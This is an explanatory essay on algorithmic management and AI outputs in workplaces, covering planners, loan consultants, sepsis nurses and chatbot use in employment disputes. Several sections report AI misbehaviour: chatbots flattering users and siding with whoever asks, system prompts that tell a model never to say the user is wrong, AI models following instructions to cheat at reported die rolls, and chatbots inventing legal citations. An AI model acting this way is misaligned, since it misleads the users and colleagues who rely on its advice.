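Workers seem more likely to object to software when it judges them. Lee (2018), in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, asked people online about imagined decisions by a manager or an algorithm. Participants considered the two equally fair for assigning and scheduling work, but thought the algorithm less fair for hiring and evaluating people. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, found a similar objection in four laboratory experiments and a larger one with 1,654 people in a real organisation. The same personnel decision seemed less fair when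 it came from an algorithm, because people assumed the algorithm had ignored their circumstances.

On this evidence, the care worker might welcome software that shares out weekend shifts but still object to a warning based on her 79%. Shifts are fairly interchangeable, and her main worry about them is that the supervisor has favourites. Whether she deserves the warning depends on facts about one client that the software doesn't have.

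Scores can also expose a supervisor's bias. *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, by Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue, found that managers at a large American retail chain rated women higher than men for performance but lower for potential, which hurt women's chances of promotion. Women then outperformed men who had received the same potential ratings. Managers, not software, produced these ratings, but the company could see the pattern only because it had recorded them and tracked what happened next. Such a bias would be much harder to detect if an employer recorded only its managers' overall impressions.

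Workers can use such records themselves if they can get them. Data that drivers requested about themselves now supports a collective legal action against Uber over automated pay and the allocation of rides. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the foundation's claim, cites a preliminary analysis by the consultancy Oxera, which found that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour than before, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In a British dataset, two-thirds had lost an average of £5,337. The foundation commissioned these estimates for its lawsuit, and no court has tested them. The drivers whose data Oxera used may also not be typical.

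### From platforms to ordinary jobs

Most of this evidence about discipline comes from platforms, which can cut off a worker's income without a meeting. Many ordinary employers must follow a disciplinary procedure first, though protection varies widely between countries. Uber drivers often lack an employee's rights, and in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to give them blanket employee status (Eurofound, *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*, 2026). The 2023 rulings did not depend on employment status because they applied data-protection law, which also covers employees.

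Wood notes that fully automatic systems are rare outside ride-hailing. In most workplaces the software needs a manager's input, and a survey in Spain and Germany found that employers use it mainly for scheduling. Sudden automatic deactivation is therefore a poor guide to what happens in an office or a care agency. The employer's control over data and targets is much more relevant to these workplaces, as is the manager's claim that the decision is not theirs to change.

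Research on other workplaces is still limited, and much of it was done in warehouses, but it suggests that the same technology can have quite different effects. In a study of wearable devices that Wood describes, employers standardised tasks and cut staff where workers had little bargaining power and labour was a large part of the cost. Where workers had more bargaining power, standardisation made the work less intense.

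## Experts who must explain or carry an AI output

A supervisor who gives a care worker a warning based on an AI output, and cannot withdraw it, has to explain a decision he did not make and may not understand. If he explains it badly, she may stop coming to him for advice. AI outputs shift power among colleagues and between professionals and the people they advise, as well as between workers and employers. Some people gain influence by interpreting the outputs, while others lose it because nobody wants their interpretation any more.

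### Two planning offices with the same software

Since 1962, every American urban area of more than 50,000 people has needed an organisation to draw up its long-range plans for matters such as transport and zoning. In *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, Leonardi and Leavell (2026) compared two of these organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, a simulation tool that draws on machine learning to predict a policy's effects 20 years ahead. It models where households will live, what land will cost and how people will travel, and shows the results plot by plot. The researchers drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, including time spent watching planners and modellers at work.

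Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026), an account of the study from Leavell's university, describes how the two offices presented the forecasts differently. Ocean's planners used 3D graphics, stressed how detailed the data were and told the public what "will happen". People became so absorbed in the simulated region that they confused it with the real future and saw little need for anyone to interpret it. The planners ended up speaking to audiences who neither understood nor cared what planners were for.

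Mountain's planners used ordinary charts and left out much of the detail. They ran UrbanSim alongside other tools, treated it as subordinate to their own judgement, and kept public discussion of the region's goals separate from the modelling. Their audiences still saw the forecasts as abstract and relied on the planners to turn goals into plans.

Leonardi and Leavell call the illusion at Ocean "artificial certainty", the belief that people can definitely know a complex and uncertain future outcome. UrbanSim made this easy to believe because its most speculative scenarios looked as polished and precise as its most reliable ones. The home-care software has a similar effect when it displays "25 minutes" instead of "probably 20 to 45 minutes". If it showed the range, the supervisor could explain it and discuss it with the care worker.

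Because both offices had the same software, the software alone cannot explain the difference between them. The study compares only two organisations, so something else, such as local politics, could explain it. An office that keeps its authority also does not necessarily plan well. Mountain's approach better reflected the uncertainty of a 20-year forecast, but it showed residents less detail and gave them less part in the modelling, so they had less to check. One Mountain modeller said of local politicians, "I give them what they want." Planners could convey uncertainty without this drawback by publishing the detail together with its range of error. Too much restraint may also hurt planners, because experts who seem to resist new technology can look backward.

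### Explaining a decision that someone else's software made

The planners could decide how much weight to give a forecast. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied three groups of experts who had lost that choice. Their employers had handed a decision to an AI system that the experts could not easily overrule, but still expected them to explain the result to clients, some of whom were colleagues. The researchers had each observed one workplace for a separate project and later compared their findings.

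At a large German bank, loan consultants typed in a customer's details and the software approved or refused the loan. At a plant-breeding company, machines photographed and X-rayed seeds and sorted the good from the bad on the spot. At a consumer-goods firm, software selected job applicants for interviews based on their personality traits.

| | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
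| Whom they had to convince | Bank customers | Supply-chain managers | Senior managers |
| Did those people value their expertise? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Contact | Usually one meeting | Continuous | Continuous |
| First response | Hid the AI's reasons and gave their own | Hid the AI's reasons and gave their own | Displayed the AI's scores and graphs |
| Later response | No change | Learned to interpret the AI's images | Redesigned the AI's reports |
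| Their authority | Weakened | Grew | Grew, perhaps only for a time |

The loan consultants feared that customers would see no point in visiting a branch if software made the decisions. The software gave them a page of reasons for each refusal, but they didn't share it with customers and offered reasons from their own experience instead. One found it convenient to blame inflation or a new income threshold, and asked, "How should the customer know?" In a meeting that Mayer observed, a consultant blamed a bad credit history. When the customer said he had no debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry the customer didn't know about.

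Customers seldom argued, because they assumed the consultant knew best. Some thought only of trying another bank, so the consultants had little chance to learn how unconvincing their explanations were. Invented reasons can also do practical harm. A customer who is told that his credit history is bad may spend weeks looking for a mistake in it, when the software rejected his application for a different reason.

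The seed sorters began in much the same way, blaming a rejected batch on its colour or size whether or not the software had rejected it for that reason. But the supply-chain managers complained that "colour" did not help them decide which country each batch would suit. The sorters dealt with these managers all the time and could not avoid the complaints. They studied the machines' images, noticed features they had never used before, and ran small projects to compare those features with how the seeds later grew. They could then point to part of an image and say that some of the seeds might come up late. Managers began phoning them whenever a result was unclear.

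The recruiters started from a weaker position. Senior managers thought their own business experience made them better judges of applicants and often dismissed the recruiters' choices. So the recruiters welcomed the software and presented its scores as objective data. This impressed the managers at first, but then they started to ask what the numbers meant. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad.

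The recruiters spent four months working with the developers on a new report, which compared each applicant with strong and weak employees and suggested interview questions. Managers used it readily. One cited an applicant's score, the highest in the group, as a reason to hire her despite doubts about her motivation. A recruiter said their dream was to "let the tool speak for itself". Mayer and colleagues think this could undermine the recruiters in the long run, because their knowledge went into the report but managers credited the software.

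Mayer and colleagues conclude that experts hid the AI output at first if their clients already valued their knowledge, and displayed it if their clients doubted them. They also conclude that repeated contact allowed experts to find out that their explanations were failing and improve them. Experts therefore seem most likely to rebuild lasting authority when clients respect their knowledge and keep coming back with questions.

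The research covered only three workplaces, so other differences between them could also explain the results. The bank's customers were outsiders, some of whom had just been unable to get a loan, while the supply-chain managers needed the sorters' help to do their own jobs. The sorters could also test their explanations against growing plants. The researchers looked at whether people accepted an explanation, which does not show that it was true. Managers sometimes used the sorters' explanations to refuse a buyer a refund, and a buyer with a genuine complaint might have found them just as hard to dispute.

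### Replacing, faking and questioning the output

Some interpreters gain so much influence that their own judgement replaces the output. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police, who used software to predict where and when crimes such as burglary were likely. Police managers left it to intelligence officers to look at the software's maps. These officers were low-status office staff who had previously searched databases for other police.

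The intelligence officers first copied every prediction into a long list, which managers found hard to use. The officers then asked the developers why the software picked out particular places, but got no usable answer. When one officer reported that the software was predicting car break-ins in areas closed to cars, a developer insisted that the place was a car park. So the intelligence officers turned to police records and to patrol officers who knew the area. They cut the average list from 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two, and added details such as outdated locks or possible suspects.

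Managers liked the shorter version and gave the intelligence officers a regular slot in their meetings. Eventually the officers relied less on the software and used a spreadsheet tool whose workings they could follow. They presented their advice on a single slide that did not mention its source. Managers usually took the advice, unaware that much of it no longer came from the software.

The intelligence officers had good reason to distrust predictions that nobody could explain to them, but by hiding that they had substituted their own judgement, they made that judgement hard to check. The police had deliberately kept data about individuals out of the software to prevent profiling, but the officers added suspects to its predictions because managers found the predictions more useful that way. When burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, managers gave the software much of the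 credit, although crime may have fallen for unrelated reasons. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, an earlier paper by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, argues that the intelligence officers' efforts strengthened the police's belief that algorithms make better decisions than people.

Sales staff at another organisation also hid their disagreement, but this worked against them. Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2021), in *Make way for the algorithms*, found that the staff pretended to go along with a new algorithm while trying to avoid any real change. Their pretence helped the specialists who had introduced the algorithm and were promoting it, and the organisation ended up adopting it fully. Sales work, which had depended on knowing customers personally, came to depend on a model's predictions from large datasets. The intelligence officers probably did better because they put their own analysis in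 front of managers, whereas the sales staff's pretence may only have made the algorithm look successful.

Professionals can also question an output openly, but this takes time. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a major American hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose lung and breast cancer and assess bone age. The tools' outputs often differed from the radiologists' judgments and came without explanations, which left the radiologists less certain than before.

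The radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer were the only ones who regularly worked the AI results into their own conclusions. They compared the tool's finding with their own and tried to reconcile the two, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the tools or accepted their results without much thought. All three departments could truthfully say that a doctor made the final decision, but the lung specialists were probably best able to explain how the AI result had affected it. This questioning took considerable effort from already overstretched radiologists, so a hospital that wants more of it will have to make time for it.

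### Nurses who phoned doctors with an algorithm's warnings

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses relayed sepsis alerts from a software system to emergency doctors, who could reject them. The software, Sepsis Watch, estimated every hour how likely each emergency patient was to develop sepsis within the next four hours, and showed each patient as a coloured card. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched the cards from another part of the building. If a card was red (high risk) or black (the patient already met the criteria for sepsis), the nurse read the patient's chart and phoned the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse made sure that staff ordered and completed the standard tests and treatments.

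*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of these nurses and seven of the doctors, starting four months after the programme began. Four of the fifteen had helped develop it, and several of Sandhu's co-authors are named as inventors of the software, so the study may be more favourable to Sepsis Watch than one by outsiders would be. The interviews still describe plenty of friction.

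The calls got attention partly because a person made them. Doctors said they often ignored automatic on-screen alerts but responded to a human voice. Nurses also tried to show that they had thought about the patient. One nurse would mention the patient's cough and the tests and antibiotics already on the chart before asking whether the doctor suspected sepsis, to make clear that this was not a "cold call".

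Doctors gave less weight to calls that gave them no new information. One was willing to bet that ordering blood cultures would trigger a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If so, the software was using the order as a sign of sepsis, and the call only repeated what the doctor already suspected. Doctors also remembered false alarms, and patients who went to intensive care without any call. The nurses trusted the software more, partly because the programme's managers sent them figures on its success. Several doctors asked for similar feedback, especially about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the software had detected.

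The nurses' position in the hospital also limited what they could say. Most had no working relationship with the emergency doctors, and one thought that telling a doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well". When doctors asked why the software had rated a patient as high-risk, the nurses could not answer because the software gave no reasons. The nurses had not seen the patient either. One never argued with a doctor who was not worried about sepsis because, the nurse said, "I'm looking at a computer screen."

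Doctors sometimes gave the calls weight for the wrong reason, because they feared blame. In the early months, some asked whether the programme was related to lawsuits. They worried that if they decided against treatment after a call and the patient developed sepsis, the patient might sue them.

Nurses had to do extra work to get doctors to listen. They grouped patients to make fewer calls, avoided calling during shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. If a doctor was busy resuscitating someone, a nurse might wait an hour or two to get through. After the call, nurses followed up on unfinished treatment. Some also waited to call until the chart had more information, because they were uncomfortable raising the alarm on so little. Waiting probably made the call more convincing, but it lost some of the early warning, which was the software's main benefit.

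The nurses did enjoy the detective work, and one preferred it to walking around the unit turning and cleaning patients. Even doctors who doubted a warning said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring calls about patients whom doctors had already started treating or had clearly ruled out, which should have made the remaining calls more worth answering.

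### When an output lends someone standing

An AI output can get a junior person heard without giving them much influence over the decision. Duke's nurses could interrupt a senior doctor because the hospital had told them to, and any nurse with the same card on the screen could have made the same call. To influence the doctor, a nurse had to add something that wasn't on the card.

The most obvious thing these experts can add is knowledge of the case. In another example from Leonardi and Leavell's paper, described by Cambridge Judge Business School, transport nurses help doctors decide whether to move critically ill children to a specialist hospital. The nurses turn measurements and their own observations into a short numerical summary, and must judge how much uncertainty to convey. Too much certainty could lead doctors to accept a transfer too soon, and too little could delay urgent care.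 The home-care worker would be in a similar position if she phoned a client's doctor to report that software had rated him likely to fall. She could add that she had watched him try to stand that morning.

It also matters whether the person is free to withhold an output. Waardenburg and colleagues describe the intelligence officers as "messengers" when they passed on every prediction. Someone in that role cannot build a reputation for good judgement, because recipients learn only how reliable the software is.

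Suppose, with invented numbers, that software issues 100 warnings and 20 are correct. A nurse who must call a doctor about every warning will be right 20% of the time. If she can screen them first and drops 50 false warnings and two correct ones, she will make 48 calls and be right in 18, or about 38%. Doctors then have more reason to answer her calls. But she becomes answerable for the two patients whose warnings she held back. If the hospital punishes her for those two and gives her no credit for stopping the 50 false warnings, she will soon go back to passing on everything.

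## Chatbot answers used by both sides of a workplace dispute

A worker and her manager can consult a chatbot about the same dispute and each get an answer in their favour. Unlike a sepsis alert, which is the same for every nurse who reads it, a chatbot's answer depends partly on how the user words the question and what they seem to want to hear. This is because chatbots tend to agree with or flatter their users (sycophancy).

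### When agreement is evidence

An adviser's agreement is evidence that someone is right only if the adviser is more likely to agree with people who are right than with people who are wrong.

As a made-up example, suppose a chatbot supports 90% of users who are right in a dispute and 80% of users who are wrong. The home-care worker asks it whether her supervisor should withdraw the warning, and it says yes. She shows the answer to the branch manager, who had thought each side equally likely to be right. Of 100 workers who are right, 90 would get this answer, and so would 80 of 100 who are wrong. The answer therefore raises the chance that she is right from 50% to about 53% (90/170).

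| What the manager learns | How often it happens if the worker is right | How often it happens if she is wrong | Chance that she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot supported her | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| It supported her at least once in three tries | 99.9% | 99.2% | 50.2% |
| It opposed her | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| A stricter adviser supported her | 80% | 20% | 80% |

An answer from the chatbot that opposes the worker would give the manager more information than one that supports her, but she doesn't have to show it to anyone. If she can keep asking until the chatbot says yes, that yes gives the manager almost no information. The second row assumes that each try is independent.

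Suppose the supervisor asks the same chatbot about the warning and gets its support too. The chance that both of them get support is 72% (0.9 × 0.8), whether the worker or the supervisor is right. The branch manager's estimate of the chance that the worker is right therefore returns to 50%.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, extend this argument to whole conversations. They imagine a user who asks a chatbot for evidence about her hypothesis. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the real world, while a sycophantic one offers examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. A user who mistakes the sycophantic examples for unbiased ones grows more confident with each example, even if she reasons perfectly and has no wish to be proved right. On average across many such users, the examples bring beliefs no closer to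 the truth.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Of the people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. A worker who suspects her boss of bullying could make the same mistake if she asks a chatbot for typical signs of bullying and recognises several. She would also need to know how common those signs are among bosses who are merely disorganised.

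### How the question shapes the answer

Even an honest chatbot can give a one-sided answer if the question is one-sided. The supervisor might ask whether he can warn an employee who overran on a fifth of her visits. The worker might ask whether her employer can warn her for taking the time to use a hoist safely. The chatbot could reasonably say yes to him and no to her, because they described different situations. This may partly explain why Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a dispute from another point of view changed almost a quarter of verdicts. Wyborn (2026), a British employment lawyer, cautions that chatbots generally accept the user's account and build on it.

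Small signs of what the user prefers also affect chatbots' answers. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, gave 106 models 20 choices between two defensible options, such as two names for a cat or two job offers, and told them to reply only yes or no. When asked a neutral question such as "Is Luna the better choice?", they agreed 48% of the time. Agreement fell to 41% for "Luna is the better choice, right?" and rose to 68% when the sentence ended in "maybe?" instead. When the user began with "I've settled on Luna", agreement with the neutral question rose by an average of 24 percentage points, with increases in all but one of the models.

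These figures show that two people can get different answers to the same question because one of them sounds more decided. They don't show how often a model would endorse both sides of a dispute, since it can reasonably approve of either name for a cat.

People may be least likely to check the answers that suit them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, a theoretical paper from 2026, assumes that users check an answer more often when it is further from what they expected. Under that assumption, a less reliable model does better by leaning towards the user's existing view, because checking would tend to expose its mistakes. On this account, a supervisor who thinks his warning was fair is unlikely to look up the rules after a chatbot agrees with him.

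Whoever supplies a chatbot can also give it instructions, known as a system prompt, that the user never sees. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of sycophantic AI, used one that told the model never to say the user was wrong and to back down if the user objected. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used a gentler prompt that told the model to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. It raised the share of arguments in the user's favour from 62% to 77%.

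An employer could use the same method to make its human-resources (HR) chatbot defend company policy or discourage formal complaints, though these experiments don't show that any employer does so. A worker who asks such a chatbot whether she has a case cannot judge its answer properly without knowing its instructions.

### What agreement does to people in a conflict

The best-known experiments on sycophancy in personal conflicts come from Stanford University. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The final version, published in *Science* in March 2026, added a third experiment and raised the total to 2,405 people.

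The researchers first tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of harmful behaviour. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed average ratings compared with the critical one.

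| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Knowing that advice came from an AI made people trust it less but did not reduce its effect on them. They also did not seem to notice the slant. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the sycophantic and critical versions as equally objective.

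Every group in these experiments received advice, so the results cannot show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people more stubborn and how much came from criticism making them more apologetic. The experiments also mostly measured what people said they would do, and all the participants lived in the United States.

Conlon and Schwardmann included people who received no advice, and their results are more reassuring. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They said which way they were leaning and then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot mostly gave arguments for whatever they were leaning towards. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided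 alone. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

People who used the more sycophantic chatbot barely moved closer together, but they did not end up significantly further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think this is because even slanted advice contained useful facts and some opposing arguments, and because people discounted the flattery they expected. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less, which fits this explanation.

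Disputes at work are probably more like the conflicts in the Stanford experiments. A chatbot that helps someone divide money between savings and shares has most of the relevant facts, but one that is asked about a dispute with a colleague has only one person's account. It can suggest that the colleague may see things differently, but it cannot say what the colleague saw. Neither team tested a dispute in which both sides consulted a chatbot.

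### Arguing with the answer

A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can object and hope that the chatbot changes it. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, asked 14 models 210 questions on subjects such as law, health and history. They then challenged the answers without giving new evidence, in remarks ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false".

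Across 32,340 replies, the models validated the user 85% of the time, for example with praise or an apology. But they kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, and dropped or replaced it in 17%. Even when they apologised, they kept the claim 59% of the time. A branch manager who is shown a screenshot of a chatbot apologising and telling the user they are right should therefore ask to see the rest of the reply, because the next sentence may repeat the original answer.

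When challenged, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. When the challenge concerned legal advice, nearly half the replies referred the user to an outside authority, such as a lawyer. Another AI model classified all these replies. Its classification of what had happened to the claim matched a human expert's 71% of the time, about as often as two human experts agreed with each other.

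Sticking to a first answer is good only if that answer was right. About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were right, so the models usually had good reason not to change them. Questions about whether a supervisor has treated someone fairly often have no answer that researchers could check in this way.

Newer models are not clearly less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

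Parikh did find that in most model families, newer versions were less likely than older ones to agree when a user ended a statement with "right?". But the same models still agreed readily with a user who said they had already made up their mind. With GPT-5.6 Luna, "right?" lowered agreement by 28 points, while "I've settled on it" raised it by 48. Parikh warns that if companies train models to resist one kind of leading question, a test that uses only that kind will make the problem look solved.

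It is also unclear whether companies gain from making their chatbots more flattering. In the Stanford experiments, people rated sycophantic responses about 9% to 15% higher for quality than critical ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. People may enjoy some agreement without wanting much more than they already get.

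### Managers who cite a chatbot

Most accounts of managers using chatbots against their staff are anecdotal. The Swedish news report *"AI-galna" chefer får anställda att säga upp sig* ("AI-crazy" bosses make employees quit) (Stenlund, 2026) describes interviews by the technology site Futurism. Several employees said AI had begun to steer everything from hiring and dismissals to business strategy and daily tasks. The testimony is anonymous and gives only the employees' side.

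In the advice column *Help Me Hera*, Bird (2026) published a letter from a worker whose boss communicated with staff only through Claude and scolded them for doing tasks without AI. The letter is anonymous and its writer admits to hating AI, but the difficulty it describes is real. A worker who disagrees with a message Claude wrote cannot tell whether she is contradicting her boss's considered view or a draft he barely read.

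Surveys suggest the practice is common, but the best-known one comes from Resume Builder, a careers website. Gilman (2025), in *Your manager might be asking AI*, reports that around 60% of surveyed managers relied on AI for decisions about their direct reports. Of those managers, 64% used it for dismissal decisions, and about a quarter had no training in using AI to manage people. The HR Digest's *AI is now making hiring and firing decisions at many organizations* says that the survey covered 1,342 managers and that more than one in five let AI make final decisions without human input.

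The HR Digest also says that 94% of managers had used AI for decisions about their staff, which does not match the 60% figure. The higher figure may cover only managers who already used AI at work. "Using AI for a decision" is vague, because it could mean asking a chatbot whom to dismiss or asking it to tidy up a letter about a decision already made. The survey is reasonable evidence that many managers consult chatbots about their staff, but not that chatbots determine many dismissals.

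MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes research suggesting that generative AI can also nudge leaders towards a more controlling style.

Workers who use AI can lose credibility with their managers. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports experiments, led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors learned whether an employee had used AI and then decided whether to trust the employee's report. Supervisors had a 68% chance of trusting an employee who had not used AI, compared with 24% for one who had. Managers might lose their staff's trust in the same way, but they could still give instructions, while a distrusted worker has far fewer other ways to influence a decision.

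### Blaming the chatbot

In one American case, an employer tried to disown its own words by attributing them to a chatbot. Daniela Melendez was an administrative assistant at Autofit, a Texas car-parts company. Above the Law's *Judge Rejects ‘ChatGPT Wrote My Confession’ Defense* reports that she told a colleague what she earned, and the colleague asked management for the same pay. Autofit fired Melendez about two weeks later.

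When Melendez applied for unemployment benefits, Autofit had to explain her dismissal to a state agency. The company wrote that she had "shared pay details with colleagues" despite instructions to keep sensitive information confidential. American labour law protects employees who discuss their pay, so Autofit had admitted in writing that it fired her for an unlawful reason.

The company first argued that "pay details" meant information about other people's sales commissions. At the hearing, it said instead that ChatGPT had written the statement. The assistant who filled in the form testified that she had pasted in the chatbot's text to make the statement sound more professional. She could not remember whether she had read it thoroughly.

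Judge Sharon Steckler did not believe that ChatGPT had come up with the part about pay without the assistant's help. Even if it had, she wrote, the assistant could have read the text and removed the mistake. She ordered Autofit to reinstate Melendez and compensate her for lost pay. The law firm Parsons Behle concludes that a person is responsible for whatever a chatbot drafts on the company's behalf.

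The outcome depended partly on the judge's view of one witness, but the principle should apply more widely. An employer that chooses to send a chatbot's text as its own explanation has adopted that text, just as it would adopt a letter that a junior employee drafted.

Delegating to AI can also make dishonesty easier. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) describes experiments in which people were paid more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and could set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie. Only 12% to 16% of them remained honest. When people wrote instructions to cheat, AI models were much more likely than human assistants to follow them.

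Inflating a die roll hurts no particular person, so people may be more careful when a colleague's job is at stake. But a supervisor could similarly ask a chatbot to "make the strongest case for a warning" and send the result without deciding to exaggerate. A worker could do the same with a complaint about the supervisor.

### Grievances written with a chatbot

Employers say many workers already use chatbots to write grievances (formal complaints). Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports the law firm's survey of 200 HR professionals in Britain. Sixty per cent suspected an employee had used AI in at least one grievance, and a third believed an employee had used it to prepare a legal claim. Fifty-two per cent said grievances drafted with AI were harder to resolve.

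These figures record employers' suspicions, which nobody checked. A formal style might also come from a union representative or a relative with legal training. HR staff may remember difficult letters best and miss the use of AI in short, clear ones. The survey also did not ask employees whether AI had helped them raise something they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

Gordon (2026), in *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes*, says the difficult letters tend to be long and legalistic but contain few facts, so employers struggle to work out what happened. Some cite cases or laws that don't exist. Employees can also reply at length within hours, which puts pressure on HR teams. Wyborn adds that an assertive letter can turn a modest concern into a legal dispute. Both are employment lawyers who write for employers, but they agree that a grievance can be valid whoever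 or whatever drafted it.

Gordon also says that chatbots give workers unrealistic ideas of what their claims are worth, which makes it harder to settle. Suppose a claim would bring a worker £20,000 if she won, and a hearing would cost each side £2,000. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of winning, she should accept any offer above £8,000 (half of £20,000, minus the cost of the hearing). If the employer thinks her chance is 40%, it should offer up to £10,000, so they can settle for anything between £8,000 and £10,000.

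If a chatbot's answer then convinces the worker that her chance is 80%, she will want at least £14,000, which is more than the employer will offer. A chatbot's answer can also prevent a settlement by convincing the employer's HR manager that the worker's chance is only 20%. The most the employer will offer then falls to £6,000, which would be too little even for a worker who had never used AI.

### Tribunals and disputed marks

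Some of these disputes reach a tribunal, where invented legal authorities are easier to expose. In the British tax case *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a woman without a lawyer appealed against a penalty and cited nine earlier decisions, none of them real. The tribunal concluded that AI had generated them, but accepted that she had not known this and did not know how to check them. In *Deysel v Electra Lift Co.* (2025), a former employee used ChatGPT to prepare a claim that he filed more than two years after a 21-day deadline had passed. Australia's Fair Work Commission dismissed the claim.

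Cases like these show what can go wrong but not how often, because a tribunal has to comment on a cited decision that doesn't exist but has little reason to mention that a chatbot helped someone write a sound claim. They also don't show whether chatbots have increased the number of claims. Wyborn expects employers to receive more claims, including weak ones, and Gordon fears longer delays in Britain's backlogged tribunals. But Irwin Mitchell also expects new employment rights to increase the potential for claims, so a rise in cases would not by itself show that chatbots were responsible.

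Students can use chatbots to dispute marks in much the same way. Suppose a student who received 58 for an essay tells a chatbot that she has decided to appeal and asks whether the mark is too low. Her tutor gives the chatbot the same essay, tells it that he has settled on 58 and asks whether that is fair. Parikh's evidence suggests that the chatbot could easily agree with both of them.

A chatbot's agreement with either side is a poor reason to change the mark or to keep it. A specific mistake would be a better reason, such as feedback that criticises the student for ignoring a source she discusses on page four. The tutor can check this in a minute, and it doesn't matter whether the student or the chatbot noticed it. British universities generally let students appeal over errors of procedure but not over an examiner's academic judgement, so a student is unlikely to win an appeal there by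 citing a chatbot's higher mark.

### Whether chatbots level the field

Gordon suggests that employees use AI partly to make up for their employer's greater power. Chatbots let them quickly find out which rules might apply and write about them in formal language, which used to require a lawyer or a union. After Melendez saw Autofit's explanation, she asked whether it was illegal to talk about pay. If a chatbot had told her that the law protected such conversations, it would have been right, and she could have used the answer to find an official source that confirmed it, without having to trust the chatbot.

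Employers can usually check a chatbot's answers more easily than workers can. A company that receives a doubtful legal argument can ask its HR department or its solicitors. A worker who turned to a chatbot because she couldn't afford a lawyer may have nobody to ask, and if its answer is wrong, she may miss a deadline or turn down a fair offer. Gordon warns that if she uploads confidential notes from a disciplinary meeting, her employer may also be able to dismiss her for gross misconduct.

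The employer is also usually the first to rule on a grievance. A chatbot can help a worker put her case but cannot change who decides it, and employers can respond by changing the procedure. Gordon advises them to discourage long submissions and to ask employees to explain their concerns in their own words at a meeting. This is a sensible way to find out what happened, but it could disadvantage people who used a chatbot because they have limited English or find it hard to speak up in front of a manager. Letting them bring someone to help would reduce the problem.

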